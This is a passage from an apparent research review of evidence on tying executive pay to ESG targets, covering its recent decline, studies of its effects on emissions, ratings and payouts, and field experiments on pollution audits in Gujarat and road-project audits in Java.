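Climate targets have declined more slowly. They spread from 25% of S&P 500 companies in 2021 to 54% in 2023, according to Vision Monday's *Executive Compensation Is Now Tied to Climate Metrics*. *Executive pay* (2026), a blog post quoting a news report, puts environmental measures at 52.6% in 2023 and 46.7% in 2025. Apple dropped a modifier that let its board raise or lower annual bonuses by up to 10%, partly for progress on greenhouse gases. Starbucks, Salesforce, Mastercard and P&G have also weakened or cut the link between pay and climate targets.

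The removals continued in 2026. In *ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?*, the data vendor proxypro (2026) examined the pay disclosures of 80 S&P 100 companies and found a net loss of ten sustainability measures, with no company adding one. The aerospace company RTX cut the measures in its annual bonus from six to two, both financial. Coca-Cola reassigned the weight of its sustainability measures equally to revenue, earnings per share and cash flow. A few companies added targets for artificial intelligence.

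These counts probably overstate the change in what boards reward, because some companies changed only the wording. The proxypro count relies on keywords, and phrases such as "strategic and culture goals" had replaced some diversity targets. Kerber also reports that some companies still consider diversity under another name, and that the diversity measures had rarely been worth more than a few percentage points of a chief executive's total pay, so dropping them affected little pay.

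US boards still use non-financial targets, but Hodgson and Jones describe a more selective use of them in *What Companies Reward*, the Conference Board's report on filings from 2023 to 2025. IR Impact's *Executive pay metrics in S&P 500 shift away from broad ESG criteria* (2026) reports that non-financial measures of all kinds, including product milestones and other strategic goals, make up about 30% of annual bonuses in the S&P 500. Environmental and workforce measures have declined, while governance and social measures have gained.

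None of these recent counts covers Europe, where disclosure rules and public expectations push companies in the opposite direction. The Dutch company ASML kept its gender measures after the US executive order on diversity, but excluded American employees from them. Neither this one example nor the American figures show what the rest of Europe has done since 2021.

### Emissions, ratings and returns

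In Cohen and colleagues' sample, the companies that adopted ESG targets were larger and had higher emissions than the rest. Institutional investors owned more of their shares, and more of their directors were independent or female. Companies in transport, utilities, steel and oil were about 27 percentage points more likely than others to have an ESG target. Companies that had registered an emissions goal with the Science Based Targets initiative, a body for public climate commitments, were about 12 points more likely to have one, with other characteristics held equal.

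The study also tested Bebchuk and Tallarita's suspicion that such targets disguise excessive pay. In a simple comparison, chief executives who earned more than their peers were more likely to have ESG targets, but the link disappeared after accounting for size, ownership and other differences.

To test for effects on results, the study compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for changes common to all companies in a given year. It did this first for any ESG target, then for each of nine types of target. The table gives the estimates for any ESG target and for carbon targets. "No clear link" means the estimate is too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

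| Outcome | Any ESG target | Carbon target |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in direct emissions | no clear link (−0.07) | −0.77 |
| Change in Refinitiv rating (scale 0 to 1) | no clear link (−0.001) | no clear link (+0.001) |
| Change in Sustainalytics rating (scale 0 to 100) | +0.23 (weak evidence) | −0.58 |
| Change in KLD score (strengths minus weaknesses) | +1.0 | +6.7 |
| Change in return on assets | no clear link (−0.3 points) | −1.5 points (weak evidence) |
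| Share return over the year | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −7.9 points |

The study covered by IESE Insight found that companies with ESG pay tended to cut their CO2 emissions only if they had a carbon target, though IESE Insight reports the result for companies with ESG pay in general. The size of the cut is unclear. The paper gives emissions in tonnes, but a cut of 0.77 tonnes would be absurdly small when the median company emitted roughly 27,000 tonnes a year, so the researchers presumably rescaled the data.

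The carbon result is somewhat more credible because emissions were linked to carbon targets, as expected, but not to targets for safety, culture or staff satisfaction. But it depends mostly on 2020, when the pandemic closed factories and grounded aircraft. Only 172 companies ever had a carbon target, 155 of them had one in 2020, and that year accounts for more than half of all company-years with such a target. The method removes the average drop in 2020, but not any extra drop at the kinds of company that had adopted carbon targets. An oil company that adopted one in 2020 could show falling emissions and a falling share price even if its pay plan had no effect.

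The rating results are hard to trust. Carbon targets were associated with a lower score from one agency and a much higher score from another. The KLD estimate draws on only 1,351 observations, and its data end in 2018, when 29 companies in the sample had a carbon target. The Refinitiv rating, for which the evidence is broadest, did not change. Cohen and colleagues say that their results on outcomes are not statistically strong.

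### Whether companies become more valuable

Flammer and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from an earlier period, using 4,533 company-years of pay disclosures from the S&P 500 between 2004 and 2013. After companies adopted social or environmental criteria, their market value rose relative to the book value of their assets, their toxic emissions fell, and a larger share of their patents concerned green technology. Their annual reports also referred to the long term more often, relative to the short term. The effects were stronger where the criteria carried a larger share of pay, as one would expect if the money mattered, but a board that takes the subject more seriously would probably also tie more pay to it.

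This study's emissions data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, in which individual US plants report their releases of more than 650 chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. The data are a strength because they don't depend on a rating agency's opinion.

The two studies could both be right about value. Flammer and colleagues measured what investors would pay for the company, which reflects profits expected many years ahead, while Cohen and colleagues measured one year's accounts and share return. The companies adopting these targets had also changed. In 2004 only one in eight companies paid for environmental results. By 2020 many adopters were following their industry or responding to BlackRock, and a target adopted for those reasons may have less effect.

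*Non-Financial Factors and Financial Returns* (2025) also reports financial gains, in this case among listed Chinese companies. It used a language model to search their annual reports from 2012 to 2022 for signs of ESG pay, a sample of 32,118 company-years. Companies with such pay had higher returns on assets, equity and invested capital the following year. But the main comparison adjusts only for industry, region and year and does not compare each company with itself over time, so lasting differences in quality between companies could produce the same result. The link was also stronger at companies with more capable managers and more spare money, which might well have done better anyway.

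### What happens to the rest of the pay plan

*ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation* (Agarwal, Gómez and colleagues, 2025) tests whether boards cut financial incentives when they add ESG targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests they should if the two kinds of target compete for an executive's effort. The paper follows 5,671 executives at 735 US companies from 2008 to 2023 and calculates how much an executive's pay under each financial measure would change if the share price rose by 1%.

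Before a company added an ESG target, an executive earned $23,560 for each 1% rise in a typical financial measure. Afterwards, the executive earned about $4,600 less, a drop of roughly 20%. This is a close comparison because it follows the same measure for the same executive in the same kind of award. The drop was larger, about $8,400, when the contract contained four or more ESG targets. It occurred mainly with ESG targets whose performance levels and payouts the company did not clearly disclose. Total pay stayed about the same.

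Some of this could be arithmetic. If a new target takes 16% of a long-term award, the typical weight in Cohen and colleagues' data, that leaves 84% for the older measures. But then adding another financial measure should have had the same effect, and Agarwal and colleagues found that it didn't. They also found that the financial incentive recovered by a similar amount when a company removed its ESG targets. Coca-Cola's redistribution in 2026 fits this pattern.

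This is good evidence that ESG targets change contracts, and it counts against the view that they are purely cosmetic. It is much weaker evidence on whether anything improves outside the contract, where the reported result is a small link to ESG ratings. A large cut in the financial incentive (one standard deviation) was associated with a rating 0.93 points higher, against an average of 60.3 out of 100.

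### Companies that were changing anyway

The main weakness of all these studies is that companies choose whether to adopt such targets. For example, 100 steelmakers might each decide to replace their coal furnaces, and 40 of them might also put a carbon target in the chief executive's bonus because the board wants investors to notice the plan. Emissions at those 40 would fall relative to the rest of the industry soon after the target appeared, but they would have fallen by the same amount without it.

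There are good reasons to think this happens often. In Cohen and colleagues' sample, companies with ESG pay were also more likely to have made climate pledges and to issue green bonds or take loans whose interest rate depends on ESG results. Gantchev and colleagues found that companies tend to pick targets in areas where they have recently done well. Comparing a company with itself over time removes lasting differences, such as a naturally clean line of business, but it can't separate the effect of a pay target from the effect of a new strategy that began in the same year.

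Outside agencies base their ratings largely on companies' published policies and disclosures. A pay clause is a published policy, so adopting one could raise a company's rating before its conduct changes. The flat Refinitiv result suggests that this effect is not always large, but an improvement in ratings alone is weak evidence of better conduct.

Emissions figures are better, but a company can lower them without reducing pollution. Cohen and colleagues counted direct emissions, which come from facilities the company owns or controls. If a company with two plants emitting 600,000 and 400,000 tonnes sells the second, its direct emissions fall by 40%, even though the two plants together emit as much as before. Flammer and colleagues' measure of toxic emissions has the same problem because it adds up emissions from the plants each company owns.

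A change in how emissions are measured can also look like a reduction. Cohen and colleagues took their emissions data from the commercial provider Trucost, which estimates emissions for companies that don't publish their own figures. A company that introduces a carbon target may start publishing its own figure at the same time. If that figure is lower than Trucost's estimate, the data will show a cut even if emissions haven't fallen.

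### What a convincing study would need

The cleanest design would assign targets to companies at random, but few boards would accept that for their chief executive. The next best design uses an outside event that leads some companies, but not similar ones, to adopt a target and doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. Researchers would track the same plants even if they were sold, using emissions data measured by someone other than the company. They would also need to show that emissions at the two groups of plants followed similar trends before the event.

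Of the large-sample studies, Flammer and colleagues' comes nearest to showing whether tying pay to non-financial targets changes results. As an additional test, they used state laws that allow directors to consider the interests of employees, communities and others besides shareholders. Such a law may encourage a board to put social and environmental criteria in its pay plan, and no single company decides when it passes. But the law could also lead directors to spend more on pollution control without any bonus, and in the test the resulting improvement would look like an effect of the bonus.

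A 2023 working paper by Carter, Pawliczek and Zhong has a similar strength and flaw. According to Cohen and colleagues, it found that ESG pay and ESG performance both rose after countries introduced laws giving shareholders a vote on executive pay. But shareholders can also use that vote to press for cleaner operations, so the change in pay may not explain the improvement in performance. Agarwal and colleagues handle the timing of adoption more carefully by comparing executives whose contracts changed in different years, but their best evidence is about the contracts rather than the results.

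The American retreat may offer a better test, because political pressure led companies to remove targets they might otherwise have kept. It is a poor test of diversity targets, since the same pressure discouraged the hiring programmes those targets were meant to reward. It is more promising for carbon targets, although companies still choose when to drop them. In the proxypro data, 47% of companies with lagging share prices reduced the number of measures in their 2026 plans, against 27% of those doing better, though each group had only 15 companies. A struggling company may also close plants, and its emissions would then fall just after it dropped its carbon target, for reasons unrelated to pay.

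## What companies report paying: how hard the targets are and how much they move

Researchers can use pay disclosures to check whether executives hit their non-financial targets and how much they earned for it, which is a narrower question than whether emissions fell. US companies report this, with many gaps, in the proxy statement they send shareholders before the annual meeting. Much of the research tests Bebchuk and Tallarita's suspicion that such targets mainly benefit the executives.

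### The charge against ESG pay

For their 2022 article *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita read the 2021 proxy statements of the 97 US-incorporated companies in the S&P 100. They counted any pay criterion connected with employees, customers, suppliers, communities or the environment, and found at least one at 51 companies (52.6%). Of those 51, 80% had a measure of how the company treats its employees and 63% had one for the make-up of its workforce, usually diversity. Fewer had measures concerning customers (49%), the environment (39%) or communities (20%), and only two companies had one concerning suppliers.

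Only 14 of the 51 companies disclosed how much weight these measures carried. For most of those 14, the weight was between 1.5% and 3% of the chief executive's total pay. The electricity company Southern was far above the rest at 12.5%.

Bebchuk and Tallarita's first objection applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. Many companies tied pay to diversity or fewer injuries, but none paid its chief executive to raise wages or make jobs more secure, which employees also care about. Adding more targets wouldn't solve this, because fair treatment and good relations with a supervisor are hard to measure. Bebchuk and Tallarita also warn that companies could game the targets, for example by selling their dirtiest assets to meet an emissions target or outsourcing their worst-paid jobs to raise average pay.

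Bebchuk and Tallarita's second objection, which they consider fatal, is that outsiders can rarely check the results behind ESG pay. That check matters because chief executives influence the boards that set their pay. It requires a company to set a clear goal, report the outcome and give enough context to judge it. A target of 190 injuries, for example, means little to a reader who doesn't know whether there were 200 the year before or 191. Almost no company in the sample provided all three. Shareholders at least have an advisory vote on executive pay ("say on pay"), but the workers and neighbours whom the targets are supposed to help usually have no vote. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that current ESG pay probably serves executives, and that even people who care about those groups should oppose expanding it.

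This is good evidence that executives could benefit, but it doesn't show that they are overpaid. The median chief executive in the sample received about $21m. If ESG measures determine 2% of that, they are worth about $420,000 at target, and a lenient board that pays out 150% instead of 100% adds another $210,000. The low weight makes the incentive weak, but it also limits how much an executive can gain. Whether executives are overpaid therefore depends on whether the targets are easy, and in 2022 outsiders had little data on that.

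### How often executives hit the targets

A company that conceals its target level may still disclose whether executives missed, met or exceeded it. Badawi and Bartlett (2024) used these disclosures in *ESG Overperformance?*. Several research assistants read the latest proxy statement of each company in the S&P 500 as of June 2023, and a language model, GPT-4o, then repeated the task to catch what they had overlooked. Badawi and Bartlett left out customer measures because customer satisfaction is closely tied to profit.

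The study found ESG targets at 315 companies (63.0%), and 304 of these used them in the annual bonus. The targets made up 14.9% of the bonus on average. The bonus was under a fifth of a typical chief executive's pay, so the ESG part came to about 2.5% of total pay for the year. The 48 companies that put ESG targets in long-term awards tied more money to them, about 6.8% of total pay.

Badawi and Bartlett could classify the bonus results for 247 of the 304 companies. They did the same for financial targets at 479 companies.

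| Result in the annual bonus | ESG targets | Financial targets |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded every target | 97 (39%) | 203 (42%) |
| Met every target, exceeding some or none | 91 (37%) | 9 (2%) |
| Missed some targets | 53 (21%) | 160 (33%) |
| Missed every target | 6 (2%) | 107 (22%) |

Executives thus met or exceeded all their ESG targets at 76% of companies, against 44% for financial targets.

The second row of the table accounts for the whole gap. Companies exceeded all their ESG targets no more often than they exceeded all their financial ones. But a profit figure almost never lands exactly on its target, whereas a committee that scores "inclusion" by judgement can declare the target met. If results had been scored on a finer scale, some of those 91 companies would have fallen slightly short. If half of them had, the ESG success rate would be 58%, still well above 44%. If all of them had,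 it would be 39%. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how generous committees were in calling a result "met".

Albuquerque (2025), in a conference discussion also titled *ESG Overperformance?*, warned that the 247 companies may not be typical, since companies that disclose results may differ from those that don't. The coding rules give some grounds for this worry, because when a committee gave a single score for an executive's whole performance, the researchers inferred success from a maximum score but had no equivalent way to infer failure. But if all 57 unclassified companies had missed a target, the success rate would still be 62% (188 of 304), so missing data alone can't explain the difference.

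### Which targets they miss

Of the 59 companies that reported missing at least one ESG target, 30 missed one for worker safety. Among energy companies and utilities, 27 of the 50 with ESG targets in the bonus reported a miss, compared with no more than about one in six companies in all other sectors combined.

Safety targets usually rely on the rate of recordable injuries, which US employers report to the federal workplace safety regulator. The oil producer EOG Resources based 10% of its bonus on ESG measures. It beat its targets for methane, greenhouse gases, flaring, gas capture and oil spills, but did not bring its injury rate below the average of the previous three years. The snack maker Mondelez, by contrast, reported being "at expected progress" on women in leadership without disclosing the level it expected.

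Badawi and Bartlett think executives miss safety targets more often because these targets use a standard measure that a regulator also collects, which makes them harder to set low or score generously. Luck could also explain some of the difference. A company whose workplace safety had not changed would still fail to beat its own three-year average about half the time. A high rate of misses can therefore indicate either a demanding target or a noisy measure.

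Luck is a less plausible explanation when results cluster just above the target. Badawi and Bartlett cite a study of the oil and gas industry by Atanasov, Black and Boutchkova, which found that when outsiders couldn't verify a target, executives narrowly hit it more often than they narrowly missed it. The pattern disappeared at companies with better governance scores or better whistleblower programmes.

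Committees can also make targets easier to meet. The technology services company Cognizant had a gender diversity target of 17.5% for 2022, but its committee lowered it to 17.2% when assessing the result, citing labour shortages and the many women who had accepted jobs but not yet started. Counting those women would have brought the result to 17.4%, still short of the original target. Financial targets are harder to hit on average, but committees can adjust those too. The whiskey maker Brown-Forman's committee switched from comparing one year's growth with that of other companies to comparing three years' growth, which raised the payout from 0% to 77%.

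### Whether outsiders saw an improvement

If executives hit hard ESG targets, outside ratings of their company might improve. Badawi and Bartlett compared ratings for 2021 and 2023 from S&P Global, LSEG and Sustainalytics. After adjusting for industry and the 2021 rating, companies with ESG targets in the bonus scored about two points higher in 2023 than companies without them at S&P Global and LSEG. There was no clear difference at Sustainalytics. But among companies with such targets, those that hit all of them were rated no better by any of the three agencies than those that missed some.

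That could mean the targets were easy, or that the ratings barely reflected what the targets covered. A 10% drop in injuries, for example, may hardly affect a score that also includes climate policy and board structure. Badawi and Bartlett acknowledge that the ratings may be poor measures.

Badawi and Bartlett also tested shareholder votes, and found that a company with ten percentage points more votes against its pay plan was about four points more likely to have hit all its ESG targets. They found no such link for financial targets. They think shareholders had noticed a problem with how the board sets pay. Albuquerque suggests that shareholders may have been objecting to another part of the package, which seems more likely when the ESG part is worth 2.5% of it.

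The paper's abstract links having ESG pay at all to more opposition, but the detailed results weakly suggest the opposite, since companies with ESG targets had slightly fewer votes against. Neither the chief executive's voting power nor the company's defences against takeovers and shareholder pressure helped predict who hit every target. The evidence that weak governance explains the high success rate is therefore mostly one ambiguous voting result.

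In slides for a June 2025 conference, Badawi and Bartlett (2025) gave preliminary results for 1,719 smaller companies outside the S&P 500. Only about 24% used ESG pay, and those that did paid out on it less often than S&P 500 companies. Financially distressed companies were more likely to have ESG targets but less likely to pay out on them, which is not what one would expect if boards used the targets to top up pay in bad times. A language model did all the coding for this sample. In the S&P 500 study, the model had agreed with the human coders on 82% of ESG results.

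### How much pay moves

Matthias Efing, Stefanie Ehmann, Patrick Kampkötter and Raphael Moritz studied 674 executives at 73 large European companies from 2013 to 2020, using data on the terms of each bonus and what it paid. They summarise the results in *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. By 2020, 60% of the executives had at least one ESG criterion in their annual bonus, but on average ESG criteria accounted for less than 5% of performance-linked pay.

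The study separates binding criteria, whose weight the board fixes at the start of the year, from discretionary ones, whose weight it can adjust at the end. An executive might know in January that meeting a binding criterion for cutting emissions is worth €100,000 to her, but if the criterion is discretionary, she finds out in December whether it was worth anything. Financial companies tended to have many discretionary criteria, while energy companies and utilities made more use of binding ones and gave them more weight.

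Binding ESG criteria accounted for 1% of the variation in annual bonuses, and other binding criteria for 87%. The 1% is weaker evidence of easy targets than it seems, because a measure's contribution to variation depends on the square of its weight. A measure with a tenth of the weight would contribute only about 1% even if its results were as unpredictable as the rest. Efing and colleagues also found that ESG results fluctuated less than other results, which is better evidence that the targets were unambitious.

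Companies also did not direct the targets at the executives best placed to meet them. Heads of human resources were no more likely than chief executives to have workforce targets, and technology chiefs often had fewer environmental targets than their chief executives. A board that wanted results would presumably tie the targets to the pay of the person in charge of the work. Giving them to the most visible executive makes more sense if the board wants outsiders to notice them.

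Gantchev and colleagues found that environmental and social targets add little to executives' total pay. Targets for earnings and operations also made little difference. But chief executives earned more when their companies performed well environmentally and socially, even if their contracts had no targets for this. To judge that performance, the researchers used a data provider that draws on news, regulators and advocacy groups and ignores what companies report about themselves.

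Boards may use performance measures to explain the company's strategy to shareholders and win their agreement on pay. Measures of all kinds were more common early in a chief executive's tenure, when shareholders know least about her, and after the arrival of a large outside investor such as an activist hedge fund. Companies with environmental and social measures also received fewer shareholder proposals on those subjects, regardless of how they performed. A chief executive can therefore benefit from such a target even if it adds nothing to her pay.

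### The consultants' reply

Pay consultants have defended ESG pay with their own payout figures, though they have a commercial interest because companies hire them to advise on these plans. Pay Governance, which advises compensation committees and in some cases management, studied S&P 500 companies that had filed proxy statements by early April 2022. At nearly 75% of them, the ESG measures had paid less than the financial measures, and the median effect was to reduce the annual bonus by 9%. The firm concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that executives use ESG measures to increase their pay.

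*ESG metrics and executive pay* (Summers, Hultgren and Ganu, 2025), published by the consulting firm WTW, compared payouts for the 2023 financial year at 871 large companies. The table gives average payouts as a percentage of the target amount.

| Plan and region | ESG measures | Financial measures |
|---|---|---|
| Annual bonus, Europe | 112% | 116% |
| Annual bonus, North America | 123% | 113% |
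| Long-term award, Europe | 104% | 103% |
| Long-term award, North America | 119% | 121% |

They argue that the similar averages suggest companies set both kinds of target with comparable rigour, apart from the North American bonuses.

But an ESG payout can be lower than the financial payout and still be easy to earn. Suppose ESG measures make up 20% of an executive's bonus, and she meets each target exactly, earning a 100% payout on that part. In a boom year, the financial measures pay 180%. Her whole bonus is then 164% of target instead of 180%, about 9% less. By Pay Governance's method, the ESG measures reduced her pay, even though she met every target. The study covered bonuses for 2021, when profits at large US companies were unusually high.

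Average payouts also don't show how much of an executive's pay is at risk. A measure that pays 115% every year has the same average as one that alternates between 200% and 30%, but only the second gives her much to lose. In WTW's data, long-term payouts on environmental measures varied less than those on financial measures, and payouts on social and governance measures varied least. In annual bonuses, ESG measures that committees judged qualitatively generally paid more than those with numerical targets, except for environmental measures in North America. Summers and colleagues themselves ask whether the high North American payouts reflect better performance or less rigour.

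The two studies together suggest that ESG measures cushion executives' pay. In the United States, ESG measures usually paid less than financial ones for 2021, a boom year, while in North America they paid more on average for 2023. If ESG payouts stay near or above target while financial payouts follow profits, executives lose less in a lean year. This is only suggestive because the samples differ, and the distressed smaller companies in Badawi and Bartlett's slides are evidence against it.

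### Innocent reasons for a high success rate

Albuquerque points out that executives may have more control over ESG results than financial ones. For example, an oil company could set a target of fitting methane detectors at 40 sites by December. An executive who works at it will nearly always succeed, even if the oil price falls. Yet meeting the target could take as much effort as meeting a profit target that she misses half the time. Holmstrom's 1979 argument supports using measures of this kind, because they reveal more about effort and less about luck. Albuquerque also asks whether missing some ESG targets, for instance because of an oil spill, harms executives' reputations or job security more than missing a financial target. If so, they have an extra reason to meet those ESG targets.

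Companies that already do well on ESG may also choose targets they expect to meet. In Badawi and Bartlett's data, companies with higher earlier ESG ratings were more likely to have ESG targets in the bonus. According to the Center On Executive Compensation's *In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans*, Ira Kay of Pay Governance argues in a rebuttal to Bebchuk and Tallarita that boards build stakeholders' interests into strategy because investors press for it and because the company's survival depends on it.

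All of this may be true, and it would clear many boards of padding executives' pay. But the success rate doesn't show whether the company would have fitted the detectors without the bonus. Badawi and Bartlett propose that US regulators require companies to report in a standard form whether executives met each target. Outsiders could then see the success rate, but they would also need the previous year's result to judge how much change the target required.

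### Long-held shares instead of targets

Some investors and economists would prefer fewer targets. According to an article in ProMarket, Alex Edmans argues that ESG performance is too hard to measure and that companies should pay chief executives in shares they must hold for a long time. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, makes a broader case against performance targets in share awards. A&O Shearman's *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026) reports the fund's objections that targets can be too complex, that boards often use discretion to adjust them partway through, and that executives may leave if they see early that they will miss them.

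Badawi and Bartlett's data support some of this. About 70% of companies paid more than the target amount on earlier long-term awards without ESG measures, and 30% of those companies had returned less than the stock market over the three years.

ISS, whose advice influences many shareholder votes, used to expect companies to tie most of their share awards to performance targets. In November 2025 it dropped that expectation for the 2026 voting season and began to count long vesting periods in a company's favour. An award can qualify if the executive waits at least five years to receive all of the shares, waits four years and then holds most of them for another year, or waits three years and then holds most of them for two. The law firm A&O Shearman saw no drastic increase in such awards in 2026, which it attributes to the timing of the change. Amazon, which has long paid its executives this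 way, welcomed the new policy.

Long-held shares can reward some safety work without anyone having to measure safety or audit the measurements. In the refinery example from the theory section, a careless executive runs a 2% risk of an explosion each year and a careful one runs a 1% risk. Over five years, the chance of an explosion is 9.6% under the careless executive and 4.9% under the careful one. If each holds $10m in shares and an explosion would cut the share price by 40%, the careless executive loses about $190,000 more on average.

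But through the same shares, she also gains from any profit she makes by being careless. If skipping inspections raises the share price by 2%, she gains $200,000, slightly more than the $190,000 that carelessness costs her. That cost assumes shareholders bear most of the damage. If the company can leave the neighbours to bear it, so that an explosion cuts the share price by only 5%, carelessness costs her less than $24,000.

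## Field experiments on bonuses, false reporting and independent checks

Pay disclosures can't show whether an oil company would have fitted its methane detectors without a bonus, or whether all the detectors it reported exist. Randomised trials can answer questions of this kind. Researchers choose by lot who comes under a new rule, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, and a clear difference later is probably due to the rule. The five experiments in this section involved factories, village officials, teachers and laboratory volunteers rather than executives. Most of these participants had some reason to make a number look better than it was.

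### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the state regulator. The system had strong formal safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

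*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the readings were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit report, and some paid as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Visiting a textile plant three times and having a laboratory analyse the samples cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

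Together with the regulator, the researchers tested a different arrangement for two years. The trial covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
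- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

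Late in the second year, the colleges made the same surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect them.

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and put 73% of all plants between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 41% within the limit and 19% in that range. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who hasn't taken a sample can write down a figure slightly below the limit for any plant, clean or dirty, and attract little attention.

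The next table covers all the pollutants. The percentages follow from the paper's statistical estimates, so they are approximate.

| Rules | Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | Readings within the limit, according to the second check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false "compliant" readings. For particles, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, while the colleges put 14% there.

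### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation describes how widely readings vary between plants). For a common measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but air pollution did not clearly change.

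The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. When an inspection found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit report.

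The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

Plants under the new rules polluted less, but their reported pollution was 0.10 standard deviations higher. Anyone who read only the audit reports would therefore have concluded that the reform had failed. The refinery model in the theory section produced the same pattern.

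### Which part of the reform worked

The trial introduced all four parts together, so the lottery can't show how much each contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, but the trial does give some clues about their individual effects.

Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. This counts against the possibility that more honest firms volunteered for the new system, and against the idea that the extra income made auditors more honest in general. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with the colleges' second readings, the estimate was in the same direction but too uncertain to rule out chance.

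There is also some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. At the plants under the new rules, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the bonus started everywhere at the same time, and the researchers reassigned auditors to plants that year, so the jump could have another cause. The evidence for the surprise visits is even more tentative. Audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if they had recently had a surprise visit at one of those plants.

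Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without surprise checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings. Surprise checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would still win business. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to take the samples. So the trial supports the package as a whole, and a board that only changed who pays the auditor could not expect the same result.

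The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, but they call these numbers far from definitive. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the second checks might start colluding with the auditors.

Credit ratings provide further evidence on who should pay auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. The study was not a randomised trial, but it concerns large financial firms, which are more like corporate auditors than Gujarat's small audit firms are.

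Reputation can give auditors a reason to report accurately. In a separate paper, Duflo and her colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy earned higher fees even in Gujarat, and a large firm in a concentrated market has more to lose from a scandal. But they doubt that reputation is enough without regulation, given the record of auditors and rating agencies in the United States. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of auditors at the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress left it out. Random assignment would be more expensive for complex accounts, because a new auditor has to learn the client's books. Duflo and her colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

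### Road projects in Java

The false numbers in Indonesia came from village officials rather than from auditors, who had been the source in Gujarat. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether officials would be more honest if they knew a government audit was certain. He studied 608 villages in Java that were about to resurface a road with grants of around $8,800. A village team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported the spending. Government auditors normally inspected about 4% of such projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that their project would be audited and that the auditors would read out the results at a public meeting.

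The officials' accounts always matched the grant, so Olken needed a separate estimate of what each road had cost. Engineers dug ten holes in every road to work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears during construction without theft.

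By this measure, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit and 19.2% in villages with one. Olken puts the overall effect at about eight percentage points. One estimate, 4.8 points, is too small to distinguish from chance, but those that include smaller works such as culverts are all around nine. Officials hid the money by claiming more materials and labour than the road had used. They rarely inflated prices, which an auditor could easily have checked.

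The threat of the final audit reduced the theft. The engineers took their measurements before that audit, and villages that were also audited during construction did no better than those that weren't.

Even so, nearly a fifth of the money was missing where an audit was certain. The auditors do not seem to have been thoroughly corrupt, since villages with worse marks for paperwork also had more money missing. They reported some fault in 90% of the villages, but most of the faults were procedural, such as improper tendering (38%) or too few receipts (17%), which look suspicious but do not prove theft. In an earlier version of the paper, Olken found that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years and so had the most to lose if the auditors exposed them.

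Some officials may have found another way to benefit, by giving relatives paid work on the road. The guaranteed audit raised the chance of getting this work by about 14 percentage points for relatives of the project head and by eight for relatives of village officials, compared with other villagers. About 30% of all households had someone working on the road. The auditors did not look at who got the jobs. Olken cautions that officials worried about an audit might have wanted workers they could trust. Favouritism would fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, which predicts that people shift to whatever nobody checks.

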